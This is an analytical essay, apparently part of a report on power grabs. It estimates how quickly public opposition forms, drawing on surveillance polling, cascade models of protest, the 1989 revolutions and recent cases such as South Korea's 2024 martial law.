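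Many people have no firm view on some undemocratic practices. The University of Notre Dame's *Why voting 'neither' could harm American democracy* describes research in which about half the participants gave a neutral answer about at least one such practice. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* reports that in experiments with invented candidates, most neutral people voted like the few who openly supported such practices. If a poll finds that 15 percent of people support a measure, 40 percent are neutral and 45 percent oppose it, the analyst should count only the 45 percent as possible opponents and leave out the neutral 40 percent.

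### How the parties traded places on surveillance

Americans' acceptance of NSA surveillance can depend heavily on who is president. In Pew Research Center polls, most Republicans accepted the surveillance in January 2006, shortly after the press revealed warrantless wiretapping under George W. Bush, and most Democrats did not. By June 2013, when Snowden disclosed the phone records programme under Barack Obama, Democrats were the more accepting party.

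| Share who found the surveillance acceptable | January 2006 | June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% |
| Democrats | 36% | 64% |
| All adults | 51% | 56% |

The two questions described different programmes, however. In 2006 pollsters asked about listening to terrorism suspects' calls and reading their emails without a court's approval. In 2013 they asked about tracking millions of Americans' calls under secret court orders. A Democrat who cared mainly about court approval could consistently have answered no to the first and yes to the second.

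Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) offers a closer comparison, because its 2006 and 2013 questions both concerned databases of phone records, although the 2013 question also mentioned internet communications. In May 2006, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to approve. In June 2013, Democrats approved by 49 to 40 percent, and Republicans disapproved by 63 to 32 percent. Yet overall disapproval had barely changed, from 51 to 53 percent.

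Party loyalty may not be the only reason. The Week's *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it* also mentions that courts had become involved by 2013 and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were further in the past. The courts' involvement could explain why Democrats became more accepting of spying, and the passage of time could explain why Republicans became less accepting. But each accounts for only one party's change, while the change of president accounts for both.

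Views can also switch much faster than the seven years between these polls. *Partisan context and procedural values* surveyed the same people before and after the 2016 presidential election on whether it should be easier or harder for the president to keep documents secret. After Donald Trump won, Republicans became less likely to want more limits on secrecy, and Democrats became more likely to. No programme had changed and no new scandal had broken. Because the same people answered both times, the switch cannot come from different people calling themselves Republicans or Democrats.

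Some opposition to surveillance now continues after a change of president. A former Republican Senate lawyer said in a report published by PBS that a libertarian wing of the Republican Party has become as vocal as the left. But in the 2026 dispute over Section 702, many Democrats turned against an extension only after Trump had chosen a new intelligence chief, so opposition still depends partly on who will use the power.

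These reversals make it easier for a surveillance programme to outlast several governments. When power changes hands, the programme gains opponents from one party but may lose about as many from the other, so it may never face both at once. An analyst should therefore count the people who object while the current leader is in office, rather than everyone who has ever objected.

### Estimating how many supporters will turn

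Suppose 45 percent of the public backs a president who begins to take illegitimate control in small steps. As a low estimate, if 13.1 percent of these supporters turn against the president, the figure from Graham and Svolik, they make up about 6 percent of the public. As a high estimate, if 46 percent turn, the share who had done so by Yeung's second act, they make up about 21 percent. If only 48 percent of supporters follow the news, these estimates fall to about 3 and 10 percent.

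The low estimate is safer if people have to vote for a rival to oppose the president, if party leaders defend the president, or if there is a foreign crisis. The high estimate is more plausible if people can oppose the president without helping the other party and the facts are beyond dispute. A flagrant first act justifies an even higher estimate, and people may also take it as a sign that others are ready to act with them. Party loyalty will probably give less protection to a group of company executives seizing power without ties to either party, though none of these experiments tested that.

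The analyst should choose a longer mobilisation lag when the first steps are mild. If the steps come three months apart, the president would keep a majority of these supporters for the first six months even if the public were fully informed. That majority would probably last longer, because some supporters will hear of the first step only after the second or third.

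## Estimating how quickly private discontent becomes mass protest

People who turn against a leader in private may still wait for others to protest first. That wait can last decades, but once it ends, a crowd of a few thousand can grow to hundreds of thousands within a month. The mobilisation lag has two parts: the wait for an event that gets the first people to protest openly, and the growth of the protest afterwards. An analyst should estimate them separately, because past protests are a fair guide to how fast a new one will grow but a very poor guide to when it will start.

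### Why average opinion does not predict a protest

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined, a chain that social scientists call a cascade.

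If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

More generally, let r(t) be the share of the crowd acting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The protest grows as long as F(r) is greater than r, and stops at the first point where they are equal. The spread of thresholds can therefore matter as much as the average. Granovetter also modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. About 6 people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just above.

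A group that is more eager to act can be less likely to do so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person acted. Nobody goes first, so nothing happens, although these people are far more eager than Granovetter's original crowd. An analyst can't determine which kind of group a country resembles from a poll that measures only how many people object.

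Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose a city has Granovetter's even spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. In about half of them, at most one person will riot, because the crowd happens to have nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1. The city could stay calm one week and riot the next without anyone's views having changed.

Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting:

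p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already acting, both in percent. The larger m is, the more strictly people keep to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 has a 45 percent chance of joining in each round, so the gap in thresholds that stopped Granovetter's riot would rarely stop this one.

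The same randomness can start a protest that nobody was ready to lead. If all 100 people have a threshold of 10, about 12 will act in the first round, enough to bring in most of the others soon afterwards. If they all have a threshold of 25, the crowd looks just as calm beforehand, but fewer than one person will act on average, and the crowd will probably stay quiet for a long time.

### How people hide what they want

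In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explained why such calm can mislead even a country's own citizens. He distinguished a person's private preference, the choice they would make in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the one they express openly. Preference falsification is the gap between the two. People who hide their private preferences sacrifice some of their integrity, but those who dissent openly can lose their job or freedom. Dissent becomes safer and more rewarding as the opposition grows.

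Kuran's theory leaves out any benefit people would get from a change of government, because one person can hardly affect whether it happens. People join a protest when pretending to support the government has become worse for them than speaking out, whether or not their own contribution matters, so the theory avoids Olson's free-rider problem.

In an example adapted from Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), a society has ten people, and the punishment for open opposition starts at 10 units and falls by 1 for each person who joins. The discomfort each person feels at pretending to support the government is 10, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0 units. People join when their discomfort is at least as great as the punishment.

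The first person opposes the government immediately, which reduces the punishment to 9. Nobody else's discomfort is that high, so nobody joins. Then an official insults the second person, whose discomfort rises from 8 to 9. That person joins and the punishment falls to 8, which brings in the third. The fourth joins at 7, the fifth at 6, and so on, so the one insult increases the opposition from one person to nine of the ten.

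A concession can have the same effect. If the government instead cuts every punishment by a fifth, three people can oppose it immediately, and the opposition again grows to nine. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed some open trials before the 1979 revolution. A small concession may therefore not calm a public that has been hiding its opposition.

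Kuran also proposed a measure of how close a society is to a revolution. It is the share of the public that would join the opposition in a revolution, minus the share that people must expect to join before one can begin. Two societies with no visible opposition can have different values. If the opposition in one would settle at 80 percent once people expected more than 50 percent to support it, the measure is 0.3. If the opposition in the other would reach 100 percent once people expected more than 20 percent to support it, the measure is 0.8.

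Well-informed observers have often missed such differences. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported some disorder but "nothing serious".

### The revolutions of 1989

As late as May 1988, intelligence services thought serious challenges to communist rule in Eastern Europe were unlikely within five years. By the end of 1989, communists had lost their monopoly on power in most of the region. Early in 1990, Kuran had pollsters ask East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

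Several events had made open opposition less dangerous. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev no longer promised to protect other communist governments with Soviet troops. In Poland, the opposition won the partly free elections of June 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans on 11 September, and 15,000 of them reached the West within three days, according to *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993).

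Protests then grew very quickly in three countries.

| Country | First march or protest | Large-scale protest | Leader or leadership fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 25 September, Leipzig | 9 October, after 2 weeks | 18 October, after 23 days |
| Czechoslovakia | 17 November, Prague | 20 November, after 3 days | 24 November, after 7 days |
| Romania | 16 December, Timișoara | 20 December, after 4 days | 22 December, after 6 days |

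The historian Timothy Garton Ash remarked in Prague that change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. The blog post *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991* summarises Kuran's account, in which each success encouraged people in the next country to act. Protest is therefore likely to grow faster when a similar movement has just won nearby.

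Protests that grew quickly did not always succeed. About 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953, but Soviet troops crushed it. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the government survived. The main difference in Eastern Europe that autumn may have been that governments were unwilling or unable to use enough force to stop the protests. That would affect the reversal lag more than the mobilisation lag.

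### Leipzig, week by week

The protests in Leipzig, a city of about half a million people, are unusually easy to follow because they took place every Monday after prayers at St Nicholas Church. On 25 September 1989, about 5,000 people marched on the city's ring road. The march surprised the police, who did not intervene, according to *September 25, 1989*, a page by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the city's former secret police headquarters. The table combines that figure with counts from Bleiker, Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the history site *WE are the People!* and the tourism site leipzig.travel.

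| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | – |
| 2 October | 20,000 to 25,000 | 4 to 5 times |
| 9 October | 70,000 | About 3 times |
| 16 October | 120,000 | 1.7 times |
| 23 October | 300,000 | 2.5 times |
| 30 October | 300,000 | About the same |
| 6 November | Over 300,000 | The peak |

By these rough counts, turnout doubled about every five days over the first four weeks. Police violently broke up the march on 2 October, but about three times as many people came the following Monday. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, a month after the first march of 70,000.

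The length of the mobilisation lag depends on which event it is counted from. The Leipzig march of 9 October came four weeks after Hungary opened its border, five months after East Germany's rigged local elections and 28 years after the government built the Wall. An analyst using Leipzig as a reference case has to say which of these events resembles the threat in question. The time from the first march to mass protest was two weeks, whichever event the analyst chooses.

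The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the Leipzig marches differently from Kuran. In Kuran's theory, citizens already know what they think of the government, and a larger crowd makes it easier to say so. In Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), people know about their own bad experiences but not how common such experiences are. They infer from a large turnout that the government is worse than they thought, so the crowd can change their private opinion as well as their willingness to express it.

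In Lohmann's account, a protest's effect depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. If they expected 500 and 5,000 come, they learn that discontent is widespread. If they expected 100,000 and only 50,000 come, the protest may collapse. People also learn more from seeing moderates march than from seeing committed activists, who would probably march anyway. An analyst should therefore consider who came and how many people were expected, as well as how many came.

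Leipzig had 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, in five cycles. Lohmann argues that they faded because each one revealed less new information. But the marchers had won most of what they wanted by spring 1990, which could also explain the decline. The rapid growth in October 1989 fits either theory.

### What the theories leave out

A theory of hidden preferences can explain almost any uprising once it has happened. Slee (2012) objects in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that before an uprising, nobody can tell whether a nation's people are contented or hiding their opposition. He asks, for example, whether Germans who didn't rise against the Nazis were hiding their views or believed the official ones. Kuran's theory would be compatible with either answer.

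This objection applies more to outsiders' guesses than to the theory itself, because hidden preferences can leave evidence. The Czechoslovak government polled its citizens before 1989 and told its researchers not to show the results even to their friends. But an analyst who knew how many people objected still would not know each person's threshold, meaning how many others would have to protest before that person joined. Slee is therefore right that the theory cannot predict the date of a revolution.

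Slee also thinks that cascade models neglect organisations, symbols and shared identity. Formal organisations seem to have done little to start the Leipzig marches. Leaders of New Forum and other opposition groups met in the city on 24 September and planned to meet next on 22 October, by which time the marches had grown to more than 100,000 people. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, based on a 1990 survey of Leipzig residents, Opp and Gern found that networks of friends mattered most in getting people to join the protests.

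But the protesters could rely on East German churches, which gave environmentalists, peace groups and other critics somewhere to meet (Berliner Zeitung, 2025). The Monday prayers also gave everyone a time and place to gather without an announcement. A campaign against a power grab could probably mobilise faster if its supporters already met regularly.

Bueno de Mesquita (2017) points out that a revolutionary vanguard may appear only where people are already prepared to join in. Countries with active vanguards would then have more mass protest even if the vanguards caused none of it, so the presence of active organisers is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems.

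### Does a larger crowd attract more people?

Granovetter and Kuran both assume that people become more willing to join as turnout grows. Slee doubts that numbers make protesters safer, since a government that can ignore a small crowd may feel forced to attack a large one. Some field experiments also give reason to doubt Granovetter and Kuran's assumption.

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang studied more than 1,200 students at a university in Hong Kong before the annual democracy march on 1 July 2016. The students said whether they planned to attend and were paid for accurate guesses of how many others would. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group how many of the surveyed students planned to go. Students became less likely to attend if they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely if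 they learned that fewer were.

A German experiment found the same. In *Free-riding for future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert surveyed 1,510 adults in the country's four largest cities before a climate protest in September 2019. Each additional percentage point of expected participation lowered a person's probability of attending by about 0.67 points.

Groups can respond differently to the turnout they expect at a protest. Hager and colleagues (2022) told supporters of rival German movements to expect either a low or a high turnout at their own side's protest. A high estimate made supporters of the right-leaning movement less willing to attend and supporters of the left-leaning one more willing. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left.

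People's friends may also affect them differently than strangers do. González (2020) used school attendance records from Chile's 2011 student protests and found that students were more likely to skip school on protest days if others in their network did. In a Hong Kong experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues (2021) paid students to attend a march and measure the size of the crowd. The payment made them more likely to attend protests a year later, but only if enough of their classmates had received the same offer.

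Lohmann's 1997 article contains a model that could reconcile these results, although she used it for another purpose. Ten people would each gain 1 unit from a change of government, which requires at least three of them to revolt. Each has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1, and joins only if that cost is lower than the chance of being the decisive third person. If each of the other nine joins with probability p, that chance is

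36p²(1 − p)⁷

At p = 5 percent, one person's chance of being decisive is 6 percent. It rises to 31 percent at p = 22 percent, then falls to 7 percent at p = 50 percent. Expecting a higher turnout therefore encourages people to join when a protest seems too small to succeed, but discourages them once it seems likely to succeed without them. The Hong Kong march was legal, peaceful and certain to take place, so many students may reasonably have thought they didn't need to join.

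The model also has three self-fulfilling sets of expectations. If everyone expects nobody to join, the chance of a successful revolt is zero. If everyone expects each person to join with a probability of 3.6 percent, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and if they expect a probability of 28 percent, it is about 57 percent. The people and their costs are the same in all three cases.

Researchers can't easily find out after a protest what the protesters had expected. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, which could have changed how they remembered their expectations. Opp replied that the survey was still more informative about real protesters than a formal model with no data. The experiments in Hong Kong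 and Germany avoided this problem by recording expectations before the protests.

None of these experiments took place where protesters were likely to face gunfire, so analysts can still assume that early turnout encourages others to join under a repressive government. But they shouldn't assume that a legal march will keep growing just because it is already large.

### Measuring hidden opposition

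Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. One group sees several harmless statements, and another sees the same ones plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". People say how many they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one.

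Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments in China. More than 90 percent of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 percent. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 percent of citizens from joining protests against the government.

In Russia, Frye and colleagues used list experiments in early 2015 and found that Vladimir Putin was about as popular as ordinary polls implied, with roughly 80 percent support. When the researchers repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, they got lower figures than from direct questions, but they warned that the method might be reducing the estimates. An analyst can treat such a gap as a sign of hidden opposition, but not as an exact count of potential protesters.

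Whether that opposition matters depends partly on how much people know about one another. In Kuran's 1989 model, everyone has the same estimate of the opposition's support, but in reality people mostly see their own neighbours, colleagues and friends. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2019) used computer simulations to test Kuran's theory and examine "zones of knowledge", the part of society whose behaviour a person can observe.

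Seeing only the people nearby could help or hinder a cascade. If each person in a crowd of 100 can observe only ten others, a single protester is 10 percent of what those nearby see. That could be enough to bring them in, while people elsewhere see no protest. Granovetter found that personal ties could also stop a cascade. When he gave friends more influence than strangers in his crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, usually one person rioted instead of 100.

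*Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* (Klein and Marx, 2017) reports simulations in which people in less mobile societies underestimate the potential for political change. Correcting such mistakes can change behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling some of them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23 to 32 percent. Signing up is much safer than protesting, but the result suggests that publishing a trustworthy poll could make protests start sooner.

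### Estimating the wait and the growth

Two weeks is a reasonable central estimate for the time from the first openly defiant protest to mass protest, based on Leipzig. The low estimate is three days, as in Prague. The high estimate is a year, because demonstrations in Iran had begun by September 1977 but did not draw hundreds of thousands of people until September 1978. The central estimate fits within the four-week attention window, and some uprisings in 2024 and 2025 also grew within weeks. These estimates apply only to protests that become large, because all the protests used here did.

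The timing of the event that sets off mass protest should be estimated as a probability rather than a date. East Germany's own record would have been little help in doing this. At the start of 1989, the country had gone 35 years without a mass protest. A standard rule for estimating the yearly chance of an event that has not happened for some number of years is to divide one by that number plus two. It would have given a 2.7 percent chance of mass protest in 1989.

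An analyst can start from how often a country has had mass protests, then raise the estimated monthly chance of one if surveys suggest hidden opposition, a similar movement has just succeeded in a nearby country, the government has eased its repression, or critics already meet regularly. A rigged election or another act that affects everyone on the same day should also raise the estimate. The analyst should lower it if the first protesters face severe punishment or are easier to find, for example because of automated surveillance.

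Suppose a power grab becomes public six months before the new rulers are entrenched, and each month there is a 10 percent chance of a spark that leads to mass protest. If the protest then takes half a month to grow, it has a 44 percent chance of arriving in time. If it takes two months, the chance is 34 percent. But if the monthly chance of a spark is only 2 percent, the chance of protest arriving in time drops to 11 percent, even with the faster growth. The monthly chance already allows for the possibility that people never act, so multiplying it by a separate chance of mobilisation would count that possibility twice.

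## Reference cases: open seizures of power

A large crowd can gather within hours of an open grab for power, but how the crisis ends usually depends heavily on others, such as legislators, judges, soldiers and foreign lenders. The six cases in the table all began with a public act. Nepal's ban and Ukraine's law were not seizures of power, but each removed a freedom or a check on the government overnight, so they also show how quickly people can react.

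| Country | Trigger (day 0) | First crowd | Peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | President declares martial law, 3 December 2024, 22:27 | Within about an hour | Day 11, about 200,000 in Seoul | Martial law lifted after 6 hours; president removed on day 122 |
| Ukraine | Parliament ends the independence of two anti-corruption bodies, 22 July 2025 | Same evening | Within days, 10,000 to 16,000 in Kyiv | Independence restored on day 9 |
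| Nepal | Government bans 26 social media platforms, 4 September 2025 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Ban lifted on day 4; prime minister resigned on day 5 |
| Israel | Justice minister announces an overhaul of the courts, 4 January 2023 | Day 3 | Days 81 and 82, hundreds of thousands | Paused on day 82; one part passed on day 201 and struck down on day 362 |
| Belarus | President claims victory in a rigged election, 9 August 2020 | Same night | Day 7, perhaps 200,000 in Minsk | No reversal |
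| Georgia | Government puts off talks on joining the EU, 28 November 2024 | Same evening | Within days, tens of thousands in Tbilisi | No reversal |

### Where governments gave way

South Korea's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly end martial law, so lawmakers and protesters headed for the Assembly building. Soldiers broke in through the windows at 00:36. At 00:50 President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered two commanders to force their way into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out. They had not done so by 01:02, when all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave nine minutes later.

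The crowd got in the soldiers' way and helped lawmakers enter, but resistance from officials and troops also mattered. The deputy head of the intelligence service would not help arrest politicians. Some troops on their way to seize the election commission's computers doubted that their orders were legal, so they drove slowly or stopped to eat noodles. Yoon also had few supporters left to defend him. His approval rating had fallen as low as 17 percent, and in a November survey 58 percent of respondents wanted him to resign or be impeached.

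The six hours exclude the time the plan was secret. Yoon had been discussing martial law with senior officials since at least March 2024, so the exposure lag was at least eight months. Opposition politicians warned in September that he was preparing it, and his office called the claim groundless.

Ukraine's crowds were far smaller, but its government needed European money for its war with Russia and wanted to join the EU, whose officials objected to the law from the start. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law on the day it passed, and two days later he sent parliament a bill to undo it. Parliament passed the bill by 331 votes to none.

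Young people in Nepal were already angry about corruption before the social media ban, and were sharing pictures of politicians' children with luxury goods. The first mass protest came four days after the ban, but the anger behind it had been building for longer. Police killed 19 people on the day of the protest, and the cabinet lifted the ban that night. The next day rioters burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army then took charge of security and joined the talks on an interim government.

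Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) write in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that leaderless movements like Nepal's mobilise quickly but struggle to prevent violence or make believable promises in negotiations. Seventy-six people died in Nepal's unrest. But activists used the chat platform Discord to agree on an interim prime minister, and in March 2026 voters gave 182 of the 275 seats in parliament to a party that had won 20 at the previous election.

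Israelis protested for almost three months before winning a pause in the government's judicial overhaul. Many military reservists, including pilots, said they would stop reporting for duty if the overhaul went ahead. On 26 March 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, who had called for a halt, and huge crowds protested that night. The main trade union federation called a general strike the next day, and by evening Netanyahu had suspended the legislation.

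The government returned to the overhaul within months. In July it passed a law that stopped the courts from overturning government decisions they found unreasonable. The protests ended in October, when war began in Gaza. The Supreme Court struck the law down by 8 votes to 7 in January 2024. In March 2025 parliament passed another part of the overhaul, which changed how Israel chooses its judges. An analyst should therefore check whether a reversal lasted before counting it as a success.

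### Where large crowds failed

In July 2020, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) listed Belarus among the governments that had proved especially hard to move by protest. A month later, President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80 percent of the vote in an election that few outsiders thought was fair. Perhaps 2 percent of the population marched in the capital the following Sunday, and workers at several state factories went on strike. But most strikers soon returned to work, the police stayed loyal, and Russia promised Lukashenko police reinforcements and lent him money. The police detained more than 30,000 people over the following months, and Lukashenko stayed in power.

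In March 2023, Georgia's government dropped a bill that would have made many organisations with foreign funding register as agents of foreign influence, after only two nights of large protests. It brought the bill back in April 2024 and passed it in May, despite even larger crowds. When it put off talks on joining the EU that November, a month after a disputed election, people protested every evening for more than a year without changing the decision. Some diplomats resigned and hundreds of civil servants signed letters of protest, but parliament made officials easier to dismiss.

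An analyst who relied on the quick victory of 2023 would have badly misjudged 2024. Governments can learn from their defeats, so a country's most recent case deserves more weight than an earlier, more encouraging one.

### Why a clear rule helps people resist

Citizens of a democracy disagree about taxes, religion and much else, and a leader can exploit this by attacking one group at a time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A leader will respect their rights if violating them would unite enough people in resistance, but each group will resist only if it expects others to resist too.

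Suppose a leader wants to close the newspapers of group A. A would lose 6 units and its rival, group B, would gain 1. Each group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance works only if both groups resist. If A expects B to help, it resists and loses 1 unit instead of 6. If A expects no help, it does nothing, because a failed protest would raise its loss to 7.

B has no immediate reason to help, since it would lose 1 unit and give up its gain of 1. It might still help if it expects the leader to attack B's newspapers next, because A's help would then reduce B's loss from 6 units to 1. Giving up 2 units now for a chance to save 5 later is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of such an attack is above 40 percent and trusts A to return the favour. If the leader expects the two groups to help each other, he will leave both groups' newspapers alone, and neither group will lose anything.

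Such a bargain works only if the groups agree on what counts as an attack. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution provides focal points, meaning answers that people settle on because they expect others to choose them too. Suppose five groups must all recognise a violation before any resistance can work, and each judges independently. If a clear rule gives each group a 95 percent chance of recognising it, all five will do so 77 percent of the time. If the rule is vague and each group's chance drops to 60 percent, that falls to 8 percent.

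Jacobi and her co-authors also think a constitution lasts longer when it limits how much people can lose in politics. This fits Graham and Svolik's finding that voters forgive more violations when the rival candidate's policies are further from their own.

Officials have a similar problem. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, point out that rulers need police, soldiers and administrators to carry out illegal orders, and that these people may face punishment if the ruler later falls. In their model, an official's expected punishment is

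(chance that the ruler falls) × (chance of being held to account) × (penalty)

The ruler is more likely to fall if officials work slowly, so each official's risk depends on what the others do. Suppose that if the ruler falls, half of the officials who obeyed will be tried and sentenced to ten years in prison. If everyone else works hard and the ruler has only a 10 percent chance of falling, the expected sentence for an official who obeys is half a year. If the others work slowly and that chance rises to 60 percent, the expected sentence is three years. Widely known laws can help officials work slowly together, because each can guess that colleagues also see the order as illegal.

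The Korean troops who stopped for noodles behaved much as this model predicts. Future soldiers will also know that a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and his defence minister to 30 years.

### When an act gives no signal

Martial law in South Korea had a start time, the constitution specified who could end it, and older Koreans remembered living under it. By contrast, a president might order military AI systems to follow instructions from the president's office ahead of everyone else's. The president already commands the armed forces, so if no law covers the loyalty of such systems, lawyers would disagree about whether the order was legal. Alarmed citizens would not know whether others also saw a violation, nor would officials know whether their colleagues would refuse.

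People can also respond to signals other than a clear constitutional rule. Israel has no single written constitution, and its government was passing the overhaul through ordinary parliamentary votes, yet people protested within three days of the announcement. They had a named plan to oppose, and former generals and judges warned them it was dangerous. Nepalis did not need a shared view of the constitution either, because millions of them lost the same apps at once.

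Protesters can lose even when the violation is clear. Belarusians could see that the election was rigged and came out the same night, but they failed. Weingast's argument is therefore a better guide to how fast people will mobilise than to whether they will succeed. When no clear rule covers a novel act, an analyst should assume that mobilisation will take closer to the 12 weeks Israel's protests took to peak than to South Korea's few hours, and should allow for the possibility that people never agree there is anything to protest against.

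A law banning military AI that obeys one person would supply the missing signal by giving citizens and officials the same test to apply. The signal would be stronger if the law also required officers to refuse to use such systems.

### How often mass campaigns succeed

Six well-known cases cannot give a success rate, because analysts tend to remember the dramatic ones. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth helped compile a much larger list of campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a national leadership or win a territory's independence. It includes 325 mainly nonviolent campaigns up to 2019. Chenoweth reports that, of those that had ended, 51 percent succeeded, 16 percent had limited success and 33 percent failed. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

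The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay date the start of the decline to 2001. The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Chenoweth's list also includes campaigns for independence, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. A cautious estimate of the recent success rate is therefore somewhere between 10 and 34 percent.

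All these rates apply only to campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, because the list leaves out smaller ones. An analyst still has to multiply the success rate by the chance that a campaign grows to that size.

Researchers do not agree on why success has become rarer. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. The average campaign's peak turnout had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010, and organisers relied too much on marches and too little on strikes. By 2025 Chenoweth gave more weight to the loyalty of security forces, Harvard Magazine reports. When police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on protesters in 2000, some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such sympathy, dismissed officers they distrust and borrowed troops from abroad.

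If resistance campaigns have become less successful mainly because of weak organisation, a well-run campaign against a power grab could do much better than recent ones. If the main cause is that security forces have become more loyal, the decline will probably continue, especially where AI could do soldiers' work.

A different count better covers cases in which elected leaders take control gradually. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden examined 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy began to decline, and nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule, according to Harvard Magazine. Most democracies that fell in recent decades later recovered at least partly, but such recoveries might not happen if advanced AI let the new rulers entrench themselves first.

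### How long campaigns last

A single protest usually lasts only hours (*What Determines the Duration of Protest Events?*, 2025), but a campaign can last years. The United States Institute of Peace cites figures from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan showing that the average nonviolent campaign takes three and a half years. For a forecast with a deadline, the share of campaigns that have succeeded by a given date is more useful than the average length. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* describes a study of 381 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2013, in which 30 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year and 51 percent within three.

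The data end in 2013, so they mostly predate the recent decline in overall success from 51 to 34 percent. If success within a year has fallen in the same proportion, it has dropped from 30 percent to about 20 percent. That would be a campaign's chance of winning in time if the power grab it opposes becomes entrenched a year after the campaign begins.

Nonviolent campaigns can end quickly in either success or defeat, so only the successful ones are a guide to the reversal lag. According to *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016), mass defections by security forces end these campaigns relatively quickly and greatly improve their chances of success, but brutal repression can also end them quickly.

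Chenoweth and Stephan are best known for arguing that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed their data and found misreported results and an advantage that disappeared under small, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They do not conclude that nonviolence backfires. They criticise the claim that nonviolence makes a campaign more likely to win, so an analyst should not raise the odds much just because a movement is peaceful. Their criticism casts less doubt on a simple count of how many nonviolent campaigns won.

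### What the 3.5 percent figure means

Activists often say that no government can survive once 3.5 percent of the population has joined a protest against it. The figure comes from Chenoweth's data on past campaigns and refers to turnout at a single peak event. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people.

The 3.5% rule has exceptions. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, according to *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024). Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei. Chenoweth now calls the figure a rule of thumb and says that organisation and momentum probably matter as much as numbers.

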